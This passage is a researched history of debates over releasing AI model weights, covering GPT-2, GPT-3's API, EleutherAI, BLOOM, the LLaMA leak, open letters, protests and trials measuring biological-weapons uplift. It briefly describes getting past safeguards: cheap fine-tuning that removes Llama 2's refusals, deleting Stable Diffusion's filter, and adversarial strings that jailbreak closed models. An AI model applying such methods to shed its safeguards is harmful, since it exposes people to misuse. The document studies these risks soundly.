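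NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had already required statements of "broader impact" in 2020. None of the six recommendations tells a developer to withhold a model. Salesforce had tested an early version of the Partnership's process in 2019 and then published its language model, CTRL, immediately. A company can follow such a process carefully and still make the decision it would have made anyway, so the norms are better evidence that developers changed how they went about publishing than that they changed what they released.

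### Access without the weights

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and offered it only through an API, to which approved customers could send text. OpenAI classed their proposed uses as generally safe, prohibited (such as spam), or to be judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). Unlike GPT-2's staged release, the API also earned money.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used GPT-3 as an early example of a general approach, in which developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of the file. A developer who controls only the file must give users either too little information to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft's researchers had tried to find a middle way with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed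 to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from changing or copying the model to escape those limits. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's computers. GPT-2's staged release does not meet this definition, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

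One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Shevlane replied that open release does not create democratic control either, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Open release also does not necessarily help the weak, since an employer can use surveillance software on its staff but employees cannot use it on their employer. He suggested that governments could set the rules of access, or that an independent body could host models for many developers and decide what each user may do with them.

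This argument is a good answer to the claim that openness automatically spreads power, but a weaker defence of structured access as it existed, because OpenAI wrote the rules for using GPT-3, enforced them and profited from the service.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the options for releasing a model on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Irene Solaiman had led the GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face. Her scale is much like the later one in the *International AI Safety Report*, but it adds staged release near the closed end. Staged release fits awkwardly there because it is a way of moving along the scale over time, and a model released in stages may end up anywhere on it.

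Solaiman then placed prominent models released from 2018 to 2022 on the scale. After GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited their language models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters mostly remained fairly open, while large companies usually closed their more powerful ones. Google and DeepMind kept the most models fully closed. GPT-2 may have contributed to the trend, but the models' commercial value was rising at the same time, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

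### EleutherAI and the case for copying

In July 2020 Leahy, who had decided against publishing his replication of GPT-2, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Volunteers assembled a large public training dataset, the Pile, and used donated computing power to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in early 2022.

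EleutherAI's founders argued for open release on safety grounds. *Why release a large language model* calls AI safety possibly the most important problem to work on, and says that some of the necessary research requires access to the weights. Researchers need them to study what happens inside a model, and some behaviour appears only in large models. The paper also argues that GPT-3 had been in use without disaster, so researchers could safely practise on models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. However, EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

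The second part of the argument was that secrecy had already failed. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get similar results by building a bigger model. EleutherAI's volunteers took training settings for GPT-NeoX from that paper. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought these actors could obtain the technology anyway.

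Shevlane and Dafoe had argued the opposite a year or so earlier. They wanted developers to consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many with little money or skill. The disagreement depends on what kind of harm one expects. Withholding weights hardly affects a government's propaganda office, which can train its own model, but it could hinder a fraudster or a stalker, who probably cannot.

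Events supported EleutherAI's view about rivals and OpenAI's view about the public. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts seven months from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 to DeepMind's better model, Gopher, and 23 months to the first open-source model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Volunteers could copy the method, but only a rich company that wanted to give its model away could match the result. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-3, people who could not train their own model waited nearly two years for an open one as good, much longer than they had waited with GPT-2.

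The value of those two years depends partly on the research they delayed. Leahy told VentureBeat that releasing a copy would not change the general trend towards cheap, convincing fakes, but would let academics study models otherwise available only inside companies. EleutherAI now counts more than 200 papers from its research, though the number does not show how many made AI safer. Leahy and Black left in 2022 to start Conjecture, an AI alignment organisation, and EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute the next year. EleutherAI's current work includes safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

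### BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, tried to combine open weights with restrictions on use. It built BLOOM, a multilingual model about as large as GPT-3, in public, with more than 30 working groups on subjects from training data to carbon emissions. In July 2022 it released the model under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use and modify BLOOM but forbids a list of harmful uses. People who pass the model on must impose the same restrictions.

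Such a licence gives honest companies clear limits and the developer grounds for legal action. But BigScience can act only when someone else notices a violation and identifies the culprit. Solaiman places BLOOM at the fully open end of the scale despite the licence. BigScience restricted how people could use its model, whereas OpenAI had restricted its own release of GPT-2, but neither approach could bind developers who set different rules.

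In August 2022, Stability AI also tried staged release with Stable Diffusion, a model that makimages from written descriptions. It first let people use the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Researchers who receive a model in confidence can pass it on, and once one copy leaks, the remaining stages have little purpose. Stability AI released the weights publicly that month, under a licence modelled on BLOOM's.

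OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered its own image generator, DALL·E 2, only through its website, and took seven months to add an API. Stable Diffusion was released during that period, so people blocked by OpenAI's rules could download that model instead and turn off its filter. People have used modified image generators to make child sexual abuse material, whereas OpenAI had looked for misuse of GPT-2 for nine months and found mostly people discussing it.

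## 2023: Llama and the first organised positions

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved individually. In tests the models matched or beat much larger ones, including GPT-3. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was then the most powerful language model available to the public.

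Meta had meant to keep LLaMA among researchers, and Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described its leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Stable Diffusion had leaked in August 2022, but Stability AI had planned to publish that model anyway. After the LLaMA leak, Meta said it still thought its approach balanced responsibility with openness.

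Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Honest researchers kept to Meta's terms. A Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and withheld the weights of the resulting model, Alpaca, while it talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, used this example to argue that openness does more good than restricted release. Jack Clark, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 decision and then co-founded Anthropic, was more worried. He wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each new one in circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability.

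In June the leak prompted a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a subcommittee on technology and the law. They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating the field, but accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment. They noted that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT refused. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding when to withhold a model from the public.

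Zuckerberg declined to comment, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter an attempt at intimidation. He said that companies selling closed models see open ones as competition and would sometimes prefer them to disappear.

### Llama 2

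On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and build a commercial product with them. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version (Meta, 2023). By late September Llama 2 had 30 million downloads, according to a company figure in *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*.

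The Llama 2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and banned anyone from using the model's output to train other language models. Both terms protected Meta from competitors. A separate policy prohibited harmful uses.

Meta had tested Llama 2 much more thoroughly than the senators thought it had tested the first Llama. The company's technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes how more than 350 people tried to provoke harmful replies. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of successful attempts against the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. Meta also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal.

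These figures describe the chat version as Meta released it. A hostile user could fine-tune that version to comply with harmful requests, or use the base version, which Meta also published and which had no safety training. Neither option required much money. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the processors to run it for about $4 an hour.

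Llama 2 was near the frontier but not at it, since OpenAI had launched the stronger GPT-4 in March.

### Open letters and PauseAI

Concern about advanced AI also became much more public that year. In an open letter in late March, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer paused. The letter did not discuss the release of weights, although LLaMA had leaked only weeks before. Meta could have complied with the letter and still released Llama 2.

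Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022. It does research, runs a computing cluster for other safety researchers, and teaches an online course. On 30 May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree with it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some critics suspected the executives of wanting publicity, or regulation that would suit them.

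The sentence was so short that its signatories could disagree about almost everything else, including open release. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, signed both it and a later statement in favour of openness.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group held its first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It called for a halt to training more powerful general AI until people know how to build it safely, and for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. PauseAI also wanted companies to deploy only models with no dangerous capabilities. This would restrict open release, but the group's main target was training.

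### The protest at Meta's office

Holly Elmore, an activist in Berkeley, organised a protest specifically against open weights, held outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) identified the participants as "concerned citizens" rather than PauseAI. They called the publication of weights "irreversible proliferation" and demanded that Meta stop it. Elmore argued that because release is irreversible, governments should regulate AI as they do medicines and aircraft, which have to be safe before they reach the public.

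Elmore's call to protest started an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. In the comments under *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, one reader doubted that releasing Meta's models openly did harm, because they trailed the best closed ones. The same reader said that safety researchers could study the open models, and that these models might stop any one developer from becoming too powerful. Another pointed out that open models also reduce the leading laboratories' income. Elmore replied that she was mainly concerned that Meta would release more powerful models the same way.

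That argument was better than the announcement's claim that Meta's existing models were "fundamentally unsafe", because it did not depend on Llama 2 being dangerous. Little evidence suggested that it was. Elmore also acknowledged that the message about weights had been harder to get across than she expected, and planned to focus her next events on a pause. Meta continued to release more capable Llama models over the next two years.

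### Seger's alternatives to open release

Seger and colleagues made a more cautious case for restriction. They thought open release had clearly done more good than harm so far, and they did not claim that any existing model was too risky. But they warned that some future models might help people make biological weapons or attack power grids and other vital systems. They argued that a developer who finds that such dangers outweigh the benefits should withhold the weights, at least until society has better defences. They declined to predict how risky the next generation would be, but advised developers and officials to prepare as if it could be dangerous.

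The paper adds a point about incentives to Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with software flaws. People install software patches because the flaws could hurt them, but a safety patch for an AI model usually removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Users of Stable Diffusion could also disable its filter by deleting one line of code, so the paper recommends that developers assess how easily others could remove safeguards or fine-tune a model for harm.

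Much of the paper looks for other ways to get what open release provides:

| Benefit of open release | Proposed alternatives | Weakness that the paper admits |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find flaws | Staged release through an API; audits; rewards for reporting safety failures | Developers may choose friendly auditors |
| People build new applications | Add-ons that the developer reviews; downloads for vetted customers | Weights may leak |
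| Outsiders do safety research | A special API with deeper access; prizes; a fixed share of company profits for safety | Developers may favour researchers who serve their interests |
| Control over AI spreads | Citizens' assemblies; public seats on company boards; regulation | Companies may capture the regulator |

Unlike GPT-2's staged release, the one Seger and colleagues describe keeps each larger version behind an API, where the developer can still withdraw it. A developer that has to keep adding safeguards between stages can also infer that people would misuse an open version, since they could remove those safeguards.

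The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, had already audited GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Rewards for reporting safety failures looked less promising. OpenAI offered $20,000 worth of API credit for reports about ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 entries, but its own testers already knew about most of the problems.

Letting vetted users download the weights is probably the weakest item on the list, because Meta had tried that with LLaMA and lost control of the weights in about a week. The paper suggests giving each copy a hidden fingerprint. That might reveal who leaked a copy and so deter some people, but it would not undo a leak.

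The access that safety researchers need depends on their work. An API is enough for studying how a model responds to questions, but interpretability research, which investigates how a model works internally, needs nearly complete access. Seger and colleagues gave this need less weight because interpretability methods could not yet cope with the largest models and many outside researchers lacked the computers to run them. They proposed that an independent body decide who gets special access, as in the earlier proposal for a staged release board.

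They were also sceptical that open release makes AI democratic. It helps more people develop and adapt AI, but does much less to share the profits, which depend partly on computing power. It does least to share decisions about the technology. One of the paper's remedies is a "golden share", which can outvote all a company's other shares. A trust run by a committee of citizens, perhaps chosen by lot, would hold it.

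In 2023 people could already download Llama 2, while most of these alternatives had only been proposed or tried on a small scale. A company that kept its model closed could also choose not to adopt them. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends that governments enforce risk assessments through liability, licences or fines. It also warns that companies may use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

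### More eyes on the model

In its Llama 2 announcement, Meta argued that open release made AI safer. It said that thousands of outside developers and researchers testing a model would find problems quickly and help solve them, and that Meta's own staff could learn from their findings. Programmers have long defended open-source software in this way.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known advocate of this policy. Elmore said he was not worried about bad people getting powerful AI, and according to the notice for her protest, Meta trusted "good guy AIs" to win. An opponent's summary is imperfect evidence of his views, but this one closely resembles Altman's 2015 answer to the question about Dr. Evil.

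In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety used open models, including Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. They needed the models' weights to find these strings, which also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. The discovery supported Meta's argument, because outsiders had found a serious flaw, as Meta predicted, and made it public. But Seger and colleagues cite the attack as a danger, because one company's open model had helped expose weaknesses in its competitors' closed models.

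Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, brought supporters of openness together in October 2023, around the time of the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". The statement accepts that people can abuse open models, but argues that they can also abuse closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also warns that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

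Some signatories had a commercial interest, among them LeCun and others at Meta, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Many others did not, including the journalist Maria Ressa; Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI; and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped publish the copy of GPT-2 four years earlier.

Mozilla's statement is more moderate than its last line suggests. Its signatories say they disagree among themselves about how developers should release open-source AI, and they reject the idea that strict private control is the *only* way to prevent large-scale harm, which Seger and colleagues had not claimed. Someone could consistently support the statement and still want a developer to withhold a particular model.

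### Does openness loosen corporate power?

Mozilla and Meta assumed that open models help smaller companies compete. In August, David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, disputed this in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They found that companies used the word "open" inconsistently and often as marketing. Their main objection was that even the most open AI does not give people the resources to build a model from scratch, so whoever owns the data centres still makes the important choices about what a model learns.

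Releasing a model openly can even strengthen the company that does it. Outside programmers improve the model for free, the company puts their best ideas into its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. The launch of Llama 2 fits this account fairly well. Meta named Microsoft as its preferred partner and also offered the model through Amazon's cloud, so a small business without its own machines would often run the model on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers.

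A later version, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), criticised both the powerful companies that tell lawmakers open AI is good for democracy and those that call it unsafe. It therefore gives no direct answer on whether to release a given model. Open Future, a European group that promotes shared digital resources, agreed in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness alone was not enough, and called for public investment in digital infrastructure.

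The argument applies more strongly to building AI than to using it. A hospital that runs Llama 2 on its own computers does not need Meta's continued permission, and Meta cannot raise the price or switch the model off. But the hospital depends on Meta, or an equally rich company, for a better model next year, and it cannot count on Meta to release one. In April 2026, Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, according to the blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026).

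Whittaker still held her view in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). She said countries were turning to open-source AI because so much of the industry's infrastructure belonged to the United States and China, but that this concentration made open-source AI a false promise. Amba Kak, also of AI Now, had signed Mozilla's statement. The two views are compatible, since open models can be easier to inspect without making anyone less dependent on the companies that build them.

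### Facts, forecasts and power

Several of these disagreements were about facts. Few people denied that users could strip the safeguards from an open model, but people disagreed about whether this gave criminals anything they could not get elsewhere. Researchers began testing this in 2023 with experiments on biological weapons. Evidence could also show how often outside testers find flaws and how many users install the corrected model, but neither Meta's announcement nor Mozilla's statement gave such figures.

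Other disputes were about forecasts. Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's warning that AI might give substantial help to people misusing biology within two to three years. Meta defended the open release of "today's AI models", which left room for a different policy later. Both could therefore have been right about Llama 2. They disagreed about how soon the danger would come and whether a company should decide in advance when to stop releasing models openly. The senators had asked Meta for such a rule, but its July announcement did not contain one.

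The positions also differed on who should hold power, which better evidence would not have settled. Someone who mainly feared terrorists and someone who mainly feared monopolies could agree on all the evidence and still want different policies. Elmore wanted regulators to approve models before release. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce risk assessments and the public to have a say. Meta made the decision itself. Mozilla's signatories feared that the wrong rules would protect the largest companies, and Widder and colleagues doubted that opening a model would change who was in charge.

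Many organisations had not taken a side. The pause letter and the extinction statement did not cover open release. The senators asked questions but did not propose a ban. The main standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had published general guidance on AI, but Seger and colleagues found no sign that these bodies had considered when a developer should release a model's weights.

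## Experiments on whether released models add risk

Three months after Meta released Llama 2, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) published an experiment on whether the model could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. Most of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, they recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology.

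The participants played bioterrorists who were open about their intentions. For one to three hours, they asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, to which most people now have some immunity. They could also search the web. One version was Meta's chat model with its safety training intact. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer everything, at a cost of about $200. The researchers spent another $20 training this copy on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it.

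The researchers told participants to be open about their motives because they wanted to learn about future models with reliable safeguards, which would refuse any plainly malicious request. If participants made only such requests, the ordinary Llama 2 could stand in for one of these models.

The ordinary version almost always refused, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. None of the participants gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The researchers could get all the key information from the Spicy version in under an hour, but they already knew which of its answers were wrong. They concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable future models will enable people to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards are. They proposed making developers liable for major damage that results from releasing weights.

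### The missing comparison

The experiment is good evidence that removing refusals is cheap and makes a model give more of the information users ask for. Every participant had the models, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether Llama 2 was more useful to a would-be attacker than a search engine.

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, sets two conditions for any claim that open models add to the danger of biological weapons. The model must provide information that people cannot easily find elsewhere, and a lack of information must be a large part of what stops them from making such weapons. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, someone who wants an atomic bomb mainly lacks refined uranium, so controlling uranium works better than censoring physics textbooks.

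Gopal and colleagues took the key information on their checklist from published sources, so an expert could evidently find it without a chatbot. Nobody knew how much of it 17 people with only a search engine would have found. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that language models make information easier to find and understand, which can change what people attempt. 1a3orn replied that the same could have been said of Google when it was new, and that few people would have banned search engines for that reason.

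1a3orn had set out to check the biological evidence in the paper by Seger and colleagues that recommended withholding some future models. Much of that evidence traced back to an earlier experiment in which students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. That experiment also lacked a comparison group that used only the internet.

In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, one of Gopal's co-authors said some of the criticism was justified. The co-authors accepted that their study did not show a significant increase in risk from current open models, but said their main concern was future ones. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to that distinction in Seger's paper. Another SecureBio employee pointed out that people in biosecurity hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants new laws based on secret evidence should make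 the public part of the argument especially easy to check.

Without a control group, this experiment could not have produced evidence against the forecast about future models, though the forecast may well be right. The Spicy version would have answered just as readily even if a search engine had been equally useful.

### RAND and OpenAI add a control group

Two studies with control groups appeared in January 2024. The first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came from RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three people each planned a biological attack on paper. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, called LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

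Four experts in biology and four in security then marked each plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two marks (the square root of their product), which gives a plan that is strong on only one side a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

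RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. But with only 12 teams, the reported figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Differences between people also seem to have mattered more than access to a model. Three extra teams took part, all with a model. Two that knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around safeguards, came first, but judging by the chat logs, its members seem to have owed their score to careful reading of scientific papers. Only four experts marked that plan, and it did not go through the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

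RAND also tested the models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The test was therefore close to what an attacker could get from a service with safeguards, and an open model with its refusals removed might have been more useful.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned the people in each half to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. The biologists assigned GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person completed five written tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

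GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score for accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average scores for completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift. The biologists may have gained more because experts make better use of a model, or only because their version of GPT-4 answered everything. The trial cannot separate these two explanations.

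The two studies did not prove that language models were harmless, though some readers took them that way. Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI likewise said that its own trial could detect only very large effects, and that nobody had yet worked out how large an increase would be worth worrying about.

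Both studies also stopped at the written plan. A person who writes a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a laboratory experiment on the question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

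The researchers had decided in advance to compare how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

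Other measurements from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the three central tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

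Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet-only group grew more confident that such models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also made mistakes that a beginner could not recognise.

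Tests on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On one test of practical virology knowledge, people with models scored 0.277 and people without them scored 0.051.

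The two results are compatible, because a model can answer a written question, but someone in a laboratory still has to ask the right question, spot a bad answer and do the work by hand. Knowledge tests alone therefore probably overstate the danger from novices. The laboratory trial understates it in some respects, because the participants had only four hours of training with language models and used models that are now more than a year old. But they also received a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

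Experts may gain more than novices. Anthropic reported in 2025 that biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written task about reconstructing a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a trial it reported in 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Trained biologists are far less numerous than novices, but they start much closer to being able to do harm.

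### From closed models to open ones

Only Gopal and colleagues tested a model that anyone could download, and they had no control group. The later results mostly concern closed models.

| Study | Models | Safeguards during the test | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Open-weight (Llama 2) | On in one version, removed in the other | No |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models | On | Yes |
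| OpenAI | Closed (GPT-4) | Refusals off for biologists only | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Closed (three companies) | Filters off | Yes |

The effect of a given level of ability carries over best from closed models to open ones. If novices gain little from a closed model with its filters off, they will probably gain little from an equally capable open one. Alexander estimated that open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones, so they would have matched the models in the Active Site trial around the start of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who downloads an open model can also modify it.

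None of these trials measures exactly what an open release adds. A trial that did would compare a group using a modified open model with a group using the internet and ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place, since a real attacker already has access to those.

Developers of closed models have stopped relying on reassuring results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. By 2026, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company was treating several of its models as able to help such people significantly with known chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, not because a trial had shown that they could. Anthropic can take this precaution fairly easily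 by adding filters to its service, but the developer of an open model who reached the same conclusion would have to withhold the weights or find safeguards that survive modification.

SecureBio, which had helped to start the argument, now reviews closed models. In April 2026 it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off and found that they outscored all the human experts on its knowledge tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio also reviewed the current risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* gives the risk as "very low but not negligible" for known types of chemical and biological weapons, and as low, but with substantial uncertainty, for new types.

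Those ratings do not apply directly to open-weight models, because they describe a model that Anthropic still controls. An open model with the same abilities would be riskier, but the ratings do not show by how much.

A very small risk can also matter if it could kill enough people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a rough estimate of the harm from open models that significantly help amateurs to make biological weapons. It estimates about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Nearly all of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. Exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total requires either about three times that chance or some deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite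 uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to commit such an attack. Trials of the kind described above could not confirm or refute an added chance as small as 0.1%.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors tried to bring order to such disputes in February 2024. They argued that people disagreed about open models partly because each study examined a different piece of the problem. Their framework asks what risk an open model adds to existing technology or to a closed model, and breaks the answer into six steps. Kapoor and Bommasani work through the example of people who make fake sexual images of someone without consent:

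1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know and of public figures.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* People used Photoshop for this long before, and later face-swapping software. One automated account on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across platforms.
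4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the result, people without technical skills can use it. Several known incidents have harmed real victims. Developers of closed models can block such requests.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend itself against the added risk.* Many of the models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can stop their spread. Platforms can still act against versions built for this purpose and against the images, but anonymous and encrypted channels limit what they and the law can do.
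6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will keep misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and Bommasani conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They conclude the opposite about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders can use the same models. This second conclusion was about the models of early 2024, and later tests of AI's hacking abilities have made it much less certain. The framework allows for this, since each conclusion applies only to particular models and defences.

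They also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The Gopal study identified a threat, but it did not establish the existing risk, show any added risk or examine how people might defend themselves. Kapoor and Bommasani say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not show on its own that open models make society less safe.

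The approach caught on quickly, and the US Commerce Department used marginal risk in its report on open weights later that year. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

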